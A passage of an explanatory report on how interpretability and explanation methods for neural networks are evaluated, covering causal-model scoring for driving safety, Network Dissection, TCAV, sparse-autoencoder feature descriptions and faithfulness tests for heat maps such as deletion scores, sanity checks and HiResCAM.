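The researchers derived 19 criteria from these documents, across seven stages of safety work. They scored six explanation methods on whether the type of output each produces could satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all, no matter how well the method was applied. SHAP satisfied 4 criteria, partly satisfied 6 and failed 9. Written reasoning satisfied 3, partly satisfied 9 and failed 7. The highest-scoring method was a structural causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with equations for the size of each effect. It satisfied 16 criteria and partly satisfied the other 3.

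SHAP scores low because it does not distinguish association from cause. Suppose a driving model makes larger errors in the rain. A SHAP ranking might put "wipers on" near the top because wipers and errors occur together, but turning on the wipers on a dry day would not increase the errors. A causal graph can represent this with one arrow from rain to wipers and another from rain to errors. Even an accurate ranking cannot, because it does not show which variables cause which.

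The researchers gave each method two points for every criterion it satisfied and one for every criterion it partly satisfied. For identifying hazards, the causal model scored the maximum of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The gap was 50% for managing data and for investigating incidents. The researchers conclude that causal methods are necessary at these three stages. For monitoring a car while it drives, written reasoning and the causal model tied at 4 points out of 6.

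These scores depend heavily on how the researchers read the standards. They took "causal" evidence to mean the formal kind that a structural causal model is designed to provide, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour such a model less. They all work for NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves, without outside raters. A causal model whose arrows were all wrong would still get full marks, because they considered only the type of output.

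They then tried three of the methods on one driving model, using 1,996 recorded scenes with seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths. In this test, they counted a disturbed run as a silent failure if the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP ranked the disturbance responsible among its top five features in 52.9% of the silent failures they examined.

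That figure is weak evidence that SHAP could diagnose a failure on the road. The researchers added the disturbances themselves and included the strength of each disturbance among the features that SHAP ranked, but an investigator would not usually have such a record. The figure also depends on the number of features, since a random ranking of ten would put the right one in the top five half the time. SHAP was also explaining a separate statistical model that predicted how far the path would deviate, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

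In the quarter of disturbed runs with the largest deviations, about 19,500 in all, at least one field of the written reasoning changed 48.4% of the time. An alarm based on such changes would therefore have missed slightly more than half of these deviations. We cannot tell how often it would have gone off needlessly without the matching rate for small deviations. The 52.9% figure for SHAP does not show that SHAP is better, because it covers only runs in which the reasoning had not changed, and it measures whether SHAP identified a cause, not whether it gave a warning.

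The causal model did worse in practice than its score suggests. At the strictest statistical setting, it linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the path, and missed fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed runs found an effect for all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method like SHAP can therefore be useful for finding likely causes to investigate, even where it cannot provide the evidence a standard requires.

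In one of their examples, a brightness disturbance considerably changed the path of a car approaching a stop signal at low speed. The written reasoning stayed the same, SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's search for the anomaly pointed to a later symptom. The researchers also tested whether a program could learn to identify the disturbance from its effects alone. It was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always naming the most common disturbance.

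## How is the interpretability of a network's internal parts measured?

SHAP rankings and written reasons accompany a network's outputs. Researchers can also look inside the network and check whether its parts match anything people can name. By this standard, a network that recognises cars is more interpretable if one part responds to wheels and another to headlights than if every part responds to a mixture of features.

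In an image network, the parts are usually units, also called channels. Each unit scans the image for one pattern and produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern appears. A part can also be a direction, which is a fixed mixture of units, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another.

### Counting the concepts that units detect

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, score a unit by how well its activation map picks out a labelled concept. They merged several image collections into one called Broden, whose labels show where each image contains particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They then tested units on 1,197 concepts, in five steps:

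1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that level as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the pixels that are either. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
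5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, 500 pixels have the label "wheel", and 100 pixels are in both groups. Together the groups cover 800 pixels, so the score is 100/800, or 0.125, and the unit counts as a wheel detector. The cut-off is lenient, since an overlap of 35 pixels would have been enough, even with the other 365 active pixels outside the wheel label. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

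The score for a whole layer is the number of distinct concepts that its units detect, so ten wheel detectors count once.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network. For the units people could interpret in the last of its five convolutional layers, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for the simple patterns those units detect. A unit that detects something absent from Broden does not add to the score. A hospital could not score an X-ray network this way until radiologists had marked the relevant findings on a large set of images.

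The method keeps only the best label for each unit, which hides the fact that some units respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. An engineer who knew it only as a jet detector would misread its response to a white ellipsoid. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so some concepts share units.

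### Rotating a layer

The outputs of a layer's units can be mixed without losing any information. Suppose one unit detects wheels and another detects grass. A photograph of a wheel gives (1, 0) and a photograph of grass gives (0, 1). Rotating these pairs by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The first number is now the same for wheels and grass, so nobody could name what it detects, but the next layer can recover the original pair by rotating back.

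When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%. Training therefore seems to align some concepts with individual units. Earlier research had found that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, but in that case the rotation should have made little difference.

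The experiment also shows that the score alone is not enough to determine how often a network is wrong. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the rotated network gives the same output as the original for every input. The two versions then make the same errors with the same confidence, yet one scores five times as high as the other. The score and the error rate might still be related among networks trained in the usual way.

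Some ordinary training choices also change the score much more than the accuracy. Batch normalisation, which speeds up training by rescaling each layer's activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of concepts detected. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 and simplifying the later layers somewhat produced many more detectors and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

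### Testing whether a concept affects the output

A unit may respond to wheels without having much effect on the network's answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues measure a concept's effect on the answer using Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017). The user defines a concept by supplying examples, such as photographs of striped objects. In one test, 30 photographs per concept were enough.

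TCAV runs the striped examples and a set of random photographs through the network and records the activations in one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, represents stripes.

The next step is to calculate the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes as the activations move in that direction. Suppose the layer has two units and the stripe direction is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph, the zebra score has a slope of 2 with respect to the first unit and −1 with respect to the second. The derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move in the stripe direction would raise the zebra score. For another photograph, with slopes of 1 and −2, the derivative is 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1,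 so the same move would lower the score.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Because only the sign counts, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a score of 1, just as it would if the effects were large.

Even a random set of photographs produces a direction, and therefore a score, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random photographs. They discard the concept if the scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but this test correctly rejected it.

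The researchers also tried TCAV on four networks whose reliance on captions they could check independently. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions, which would make a network less accurate only if it had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people also tried to judge from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

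Such a score can help explain a medical model's errors. One model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4, and it often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less importance at level 1.

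This gave the doctor a plausible reason for a common error and a possible correction, although TCAV cannot make the correction itself. TCAV did not show which patients the model had graded wrongly. Its score is calculated over all the images in a class, so someone must already know the right grades.

Kim and colleagues also briefly tested whether TCAV could warn of misclassified images. They created images that a network wrongly classified as zebras with 99% or 100% confidence, some from random noise and some by imperceptibly altering other photographs. Across these images, the pattern of concept scores differed from the pattern for real zebras. They suggest that a system could store the usual pattern for each class and raise an alert when an image departs from it, but they caution that this may not be enough for a defence. Because they compared groups of deliberately manipulated images,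 the result is little evidence of whether TCAV could flag a single misread scan.

### The inspectability curve

By 2021 researchers had several ways to match units with concepts, but Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) argued in *Semantic Bottlenecks* that the field still lacked a unifying measure. They worked on networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, a task that matters for automated driving.

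They had three objections to Network Dissection. Its IoU cut-off of 0.04 gives a "false sense of security", because a layer can get a perfect score even if every unit barely matches its concept. The rule that a unit is active in 0.5% of positions works badly for units that are either on or off. In one such layer, Network Dissection labelled 4 of 25 units, while their own method labelled 20. IoU also penalises small concepts, because a few stray pixels lower the score more when the concept covers few pixels. They had trained one unit to detect hair, but its best match by IoU was "torso".

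Their measure averages two IoUs, one for the concept and one for everything else. Suppose the images containing the wheel detector's 400 active pixels have 10,000 pixels in total. The IoU for wheels is 0.125, as before. For everything else, 9,200 pixels are both inactive and unlabelled, and 9,900 are inactive, unlabelled or both, so the IoU is 0.929. The average is 0.527. The method adjusts the activation level separately for each unit and concept to maximize this average, then assigns each unit the concept with the highest average.

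A curve then shows the share of a layer's units whose average is above a cut-off, as the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 1. The layer's score is twice the area under this curve, and ranges from 0 to 1. This equals the mean, over all units, of twice the amount by which each average exceeds 0.5. The wheel detector would contribute 0.054 if 0.527 were its best average, and a perfect detector would contribute 1, though Network Dissection would count both simply as detectors.

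Ordinary street-scene networks score poorly on this measure, at about 0.1 or less in the layers for which Losch and colleagues give figures. The few matches also tend not to hold when the activation level changes. For example, a unit may match "wheel" when strongly active but respond to other things when weakly active. On a companion measure of this stability, ordinary layers score below 0.1 out of 1.

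The researchers raised the score by inserting a narrow layer, called a semantic bottleneck, that all later calculations depend on. The best version's units scored about 0.6 when compared with the 19 classes that the network was trained to output. They had come to represent things like "road" and "building", which are close to the final answers. Such units are easy to name but offer little independent check. An engineer who asks why the network labelled a patch as road would learn only that its road unit was active there. Bottleneck units trained to detect wheels, windows and other parts could give a more useful reason, but they matched their concepts less well, scoring at most 0.2 on Broden.

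### Scoring units without labels

Labelling concepts pixel by pixel is slow, and so is asking people about every unit. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates a test that earlier researchers had given to people. A participant sees some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images activates the unit more. If people usually choose correctly, they have understood something about what the unit responds to.

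The automated version replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For example, the new image that activates the unit strongly might have an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.4 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.2. The other new image might have average similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, a difference of −0.1. A formula converts the gap between these differences, 0.3, into a probability of choosing correctly. A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps give higher probabilities. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such tasks.

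The scores agree closely with the results of human tests, with a correlation of 0.80 across 767 units from nine models. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82, because each human result was an average over only 30 people. The researchers then used the score to choose untested units, the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks, and gave them to 236 people. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units much easier than randomly chosen ones, and the low-scoring units much harder.

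With automation, they scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as superposition would predict if having more units means fewer concepts have to share a unit.

A high score means a person could probably predict which images activate the unit, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could put the pattern into words. The standard test uses only images that activate the unit very strongly or very weakly, so it may miss other concepts that activate it moderately.

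### Features in language models

For language models, researchers often try to separate concepts that share units. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from as few features as possible, so usually fewer than 1% are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as mathematical terms or misspelled words.

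The autoencoder's features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. With tens of thousands of features, researchers usually use a language model, which reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "terms from mathematics". A scoring method then tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores to rate descriptions of a network's features, each with a maximum of 1 and a chance level of 0.5. For the detection score, a language model reads the description and predicts which of several passages activate the feature. For the fuzz score, it judges whether the words highlighted in a passage activated the feature or were chosen at random. The embedding score tests whether the description is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others, using a numerical measure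 of similarity instead of a language model as judge. A description with a high detection score and a low fuzz score probably has the right topic but misses the particular words that activate the feature.

A low score can result from a fault in the feature or in its description. DECODE is a tool that helps researchers tell which, using four categories of fault.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Source | Possible remedy |
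|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to passages with nothing in common | Feature | Leave the feature out |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | Feature | Retrain the autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The description omits a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Description | Rewrite the description |
| Missed context | The description omits a shared topic, field or tone | Description | Rewrite the description |

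It matters whether the feature or its description is poor, because correcting the description may make a good feature useful, but no amount of rewriting will produce a good description of a feature that responds to nothing in particular.

The scores can fail to detect incoherent splitting. Two features may each respond to an arbitrary half of all mathematical terms, yet neither shows a problem when examined alone. A monitor that tracked only one of them would miss half the cases, even though the feature had a convincing label and possibly a good score. DECODE therefore begins by comparing pairs of similar features. In one pair from Gemma-2-9b, an open language model, both features responded to words beginning with "sta".

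There is no list of correct descriptions to check against, so DECODE relies partly on agreement between language models. Three models each describe every feature, and each description receives three scores, which gives nine scores per feature. Researchers inspect a sample of the features themselves, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest of the 16,384. Dohyun Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the describing models may share biases and so could agree on a wrong description. One of the three, Llama 3.1, also does the scoring. The researchers argue that asking it to classify passages, rather than rate descriptions, reduces its tendency to favour its own descriptions.

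### Do higher scores go with fewer errors?

A network can reach a wrong answer through parts that are accurately labelled. In the earlier example of the horse on grass, a unit might match the grass almost perfectly and still push the network towards "cow". Similarly, an accurately described feature for legal citations could be active while a language model cites a case that does not exist. Scores for units and features measure whether the label fits the part, not whether the part was a good reason for the output or whether the output is right.

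The scores could still be useful for choosing between models if networks with more interpretable parts made fewer errors. Bau and colleagues found some evidence for this. They used the last convolutional layer of several networks to recognise 40 human actions in photographs, which the networks had not been trained to do. Layers that detected more distinct objects tended to give better accuracy. But the most accurate network had fewer object detectors than a version of the same design that was trained on scenes.

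Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite with many more models. Among the 835, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of about −0.5. When they tracked a single network during training, its interpretability peaked after the first pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

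The two findings may be compatible. Bau and colleagues counted how many different objects a layer detects, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged how predictable its units are. A layer full of colour detectors would score badly on the first measure and well on the second. The tasks also differed. Still, given the disagreement, a buyer could not use interpretability as a proxy for accuracy without asking which score the seller had used.

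With the best kind of bottleneck in a late layer, the parts of the street-scene networks became much easier to name, and the inspectability score rose from about 0.1 to 0.6. Segmentation accuracy fell slightly, by 2.2 percentage points in both of the networks that Losch and colleagues tested, so the results don't fit either pattern neatly.

All of these comparisons concern a network's average accuracy. A radiologist who already uses a network needs to know which of its outputs are wrong, and a single score for the whole network can't show that. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018) proposed a more relevant test. It replaced each image with a written description, made a prediction from the text, and judged the description partly by whether a person or a program could use it to detect failed predictions. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (2019) reported interpretable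 results for most predictions, at over 99% accuracy, on street scenes. An ordinary confidence score can also pick out the more reliable predictions, so it would be the natural comparison. Losch and colleagues suggest that conflicting concepts in different layers might reveal a failure, but leave the idea for future work.

The measures are more clearly useful to developers looking for shortcuts. The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues studied relied partly on markers at the edge of an X-ray. Before any hospital installs such a model, a developer could collect examples of these markers and use TCAV to test whether they raise the score for COVID-19, though she would have to think of the markers first. Network Dissection does not require her to guess, but it can find only the concepts in its labelled collection, and Broden's everyday objects and scenes would be little help with X-rays.

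## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

If a unit in a network is labeled a wheel detector, researchers can check the label against photographs in which someone has outlined every wheel. No similar record exists for checking a heat map, which is meant to show the parts of an image a network relied on. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that people cannot create this record by hand, since anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Almost every measure therefore tests something else that should accompany a good explanation.

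Faithfulness measures compare an explanation with the network's behaviour, and plausibility measures compare it with human judgment. For the COVID-19 detectors that relied on side markers, a heat map of the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the markers, which would seem implausible. Many researchers have measured neither property. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, one in three relied entirely on anecdotes and one in seven included a user study. Skipping these measurements is risky when the explanation is a picture, because a striking image can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*.

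### Removing the highlighted parts

The most common way to test faithfulness is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such scores for heat maps. For the deletion score, a program blanks out the pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the predicted label at each step. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 as the program removes each quarter of the image, the area is 0.29. If a second heat map of the same image gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0, the area is 0.51, so the first map better identified the pixels that mattered.

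The insertion score works in the other direction. The program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. Neither score involves a person's opinion. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a heat map scores better for including the road.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use a similar pair of scores for text:

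- Comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the highlighted words
- Sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the highlighted words alone

Suppose a network gives a legal complaint a 0.90 probability of success. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, which is good because removing the words made a large difference. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05, which is also good because the words alone were nearly enough to produce the prediction. When an explanation scores every word instead of highlighting some, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

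All four scores test the network on altered inputs that look like nothing it was trained on. The network can behave strangely on such inputs, so a fall in probability may be a reaction to the damage rather than to the loss of evidence. A grey patch over a dark lung might even look like fluid and raise the predicted probability of disease. Petsiuk and colleagues note that restoring an oval region to a blank background could lead a classifier to predict "balloon". To reduce this problem, they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The scores therefore depend partly on how the researcher fills in the missing pixels.

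Redundant evidence causes a different error. If a complaint contains two passages that are each enough for the prediction, removing one changes little, so an explanation that correctly highlights that passage scores poorly on comprehensiveness. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with images where the highlighted region and the rest of the picture each produced the right prediction on its own. In the same paper, a heat map covering about 25% of an image and one covering about 89% had identical deletion scores and nearly identical insertion scores, although most of the larger region was unnecessary.

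Retraining is one way to deal with the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete the pixels ranked as most important from every image in the dataset, train a new network on the damaged images and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on damaged images, a large fall suggests that the deleted pixels held useful information. Singh and colleagues object that the procedure takes a lot of computation, introduces its own biases and gives one score for a whole dataset, which does not measure the quality of the explanation for a particular patient.

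ROAR can also give an accurate heat map a bad score when a network relies on a shortcut, which is the case that matters most for silent failures. For the network that recognised cows by the grass, an accurate heat map would highlight the grass, and ROAR would remove the grass from every photograph. The new network could then learn the shapes of cows and horses and be just as accurate. The heat map would score badly because ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the task, and the task can be done without the shortcut.

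### Predicting the effect of a change

Yeh and colleagues introduced a more general score, called infidelity, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). They treat an attribution as a prediction of how much the network's score will fall if the input changes. For an input *x*, attributions *φ*, a change *I* and a network score *s*:

Infidelity = average of [*φ* · *I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*))]²

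The term *φ* · *I* multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Suppose an explanation gives a patient's temperature an attribution of 0.3 per degree and the white cell count 0.1 per unit. Lowering the temperature by one degree should reduce the model's score by 0.3. If the score falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.04. Lowering both features by one should reduce the score by 0.4, and if it does, the error is zero. The infidelity over these two changes is the average of the squared errors, 0.02, and lower is better.

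*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates this procedure into a rule that generates the altered inputs, an assessment of each one, and an average. The choice of rule largely determines which explanation ranks highest. When the changes are very small, the plain gradient does almost perfectly, because it is the rate at which the score responds to small changes. But a radiologist wants to know how the score would change if a whole shadow were missing from the lung, not if it were 1% fainter, and the gradient may predict the effect of such a large change badly. Testing large changes would address her question, but it brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

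In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) replace a feature with a range of values it might have had, rather than blanking it out. They calculate how wrong the prediction would be on average without the feature's true value, then check whether features with larger errors also have larger attributions. This can still create impossible patients, such as an 80-kilogram newborn, unless the replacement values take the other features into account.

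In the same paper, Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes insignificantly. If two scans differ only by invisible noise and the network gives the same output for both, a doctor would reasonably distrust heat maps that highlight different organs. However, low sensitivity is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that produced the same heat map for every patient would have a sensitivity of zero.

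### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not require removing pixels. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the heat maps before and after. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change.

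In the other test, a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produced the same heat map for a CT scan whether the network had trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the test because they produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative influences on the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting maps by Grad-CAM's. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed.

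The results for two other methods depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Both methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps before and after were similar if the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the label, but the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately once they took this into account. An engineer judging such a map by eye could easily accept it as an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

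Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained network. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this resemblance makes such maps persuasive. Gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, and edges also draw people's eyes, so the maps look sensible whatever the network has learned.

A saliency method may fail a sanity check as easily because of the test images as because of the method itself. If a picture contains a single object, nearly any map will highlight it, whether or not the network has been trained. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. With these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed, as did plain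 gradients. The paper accepts that a map is useless for explaining a model it does not depend on, but concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer either method over the other.

### What Grad-CAM can get wrong

Grad-CAM passed the original checks but is not always faithful. Draelos and Carin proved that it can highlight places that did not raise the network's score. In the networks they considered, the last convolutional layer produces activation maps. A final layer then multiplies each number in those maps by its own weight and adds up the products to give the score for a label. Grad-CAM averages the weights for each map before multiplying, so it loses the differences in weight between places.

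Suppose one map has two positions, left and right, and the activation is 2 in both. The weight is 3 on the left and −1 on the right, so the left adds 6 to the label's score and the right subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives both positions a value of 2, so it highlights them equally even though the right counted against the label. Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and gives 6 and −2, the actual contributions.

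The proof covers only networks that end in a single layer of this kind, with HiResCAM applied to the last convolutional layer. For other networks, neither method has a guarantee. In many common designs, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, the network averages each map before the final layer, so the two methods give identical results. The guarantee also applies to positions in a coarse grid deep inside the network. Each position can depend on a large part of the original image, so even a perfect HiResCAM map does not identify individual pixels.

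Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers which method's heat map focused more on the object, for 250 combinations of image and label. Workers chose Grad-CAM more often than HiResCAM for 18 of 20 types of object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. Both maps explained the same prediction by the same network, so workers tended to choose the less faithful explanation, Grad-CAM.

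With medical scans, Grad-CAM sometimes made the opposite error. On chest CT scans, it suggested that a network had predicted two lung abnormalities from the body wall and the heart, whereas HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected predictions that were based on the right organ.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of plausibility among the medical studies considered here. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how closely experts agree. The researchers compared heat maps from seven methods with the first set of outlines.

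Two scores measured how well the heat maps matched the outlines. One was the IoU of the heat map and the outline, the measure of overlap that Network Dissection uses for units. The other was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heat map fell inside the outline. A map can do well on one and badly on the other. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the IoU was only 0.078, but the brightest point fell inside the outline.

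Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best, but its average IoU was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two of the ten findings, partly collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

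When a heat map is a poor match, Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the map or the network is at fault. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks had a ROC-AUC of 0.969, but the heat maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 36%. A network might recognise a tube from a short stretch of it, in which case a faithful map would not cover the rest. It might also rely on something else that tends to appear with a tube. Draelos and Carin's result implies that if the DenseNets had the standard ending and the maps came from the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM's averaging did no harm, and the mismatch came from what the network relied on or from the coarse grid.

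Draelos and Carin argue against using IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a map that faithfully shows a network's reliance on a shortcut will overlap poorly with the object. They would instead use IoU to judge the network, once the explanation method has been proven faithful. A low IoU would then be a warning that the network may be relying on the wrong part of the image.

The chest X-ray study shows little about what heat maps look like when a network fails silently, because its main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding. The researchers chose these so that the heat maps would not lose points for the network's mistakes. They did find that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, so the confidence score may already provide some of the information in a poor heat map.

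### Do the measures agree?

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of one network's prediction that a woman has diabetes. Her body mass index counted against diabetes in the explanation from SHAP but in favour of it in the one from integrated gradients. A doctor who used both of these common methods would get opposite answers about how the patient's weight had affected the prediction.

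Several scores measure how far two explanations agree. Suppose one explanation lists glucose, body mass index and age as the top three features, all in favour of diabetes. The other lists glucose in favour, then body mass index and blood pressure against. Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same position, and is 2/3 as well. Sign agreement requires them to have the same direction, and is 1/3. These scores show that at least one explanation is inaccurate or that the methods answer different questions, but not which explanation to trust.

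Faithfulness scores conflict too, so they do not resolve the disagreement. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calculated insertion and deletion scores for many methods. The table shows the scores of seven of these methods on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
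| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| ε-LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE, XRAI and LIME, which highlight whole regions, have the three worst deletion scores in the table. The other four methods rate individual pixels. They probably score better because deleting scattered pixels leaves a speckled image that the network misreads, so the probability falls quickly whether or not those pixels held the evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently in RISE because such slight changes can have large effects. The scores also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.26 for RISE's insertion score.

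The tie for the best deletion score casts more doubt on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP are equivalent to gradient × input, one of the methods whose maps still showed a bird after much of the network had been replaced with random numbers.

DeYoung and colleagues found that, for text, the most faithful explanation method is often not the most plausible. They compared LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results, with attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence on five of seven datasets, but LIME was more comprehensive on all seven. In a fact-checking task, removing the words with the most attention lowered the network's confidence by 0.037 on average, hardly more than the 0.034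 for randomly chosen words.

Researchers can check an explanation against the right answer when the model is simple enough to read. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME on a small decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a medieval Bible. LIME reports how well its linear model fits, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the original features, LIME correctly ranked the ones the tree used, but the fit was 0.13. When the researchers replaced three features with a meaningless value, the fit rose to 0.39 even though LIME got some of the reasons backwards, so a user who chose the explanation with the better fit would have chosen the wrong one.

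### Newer proposals

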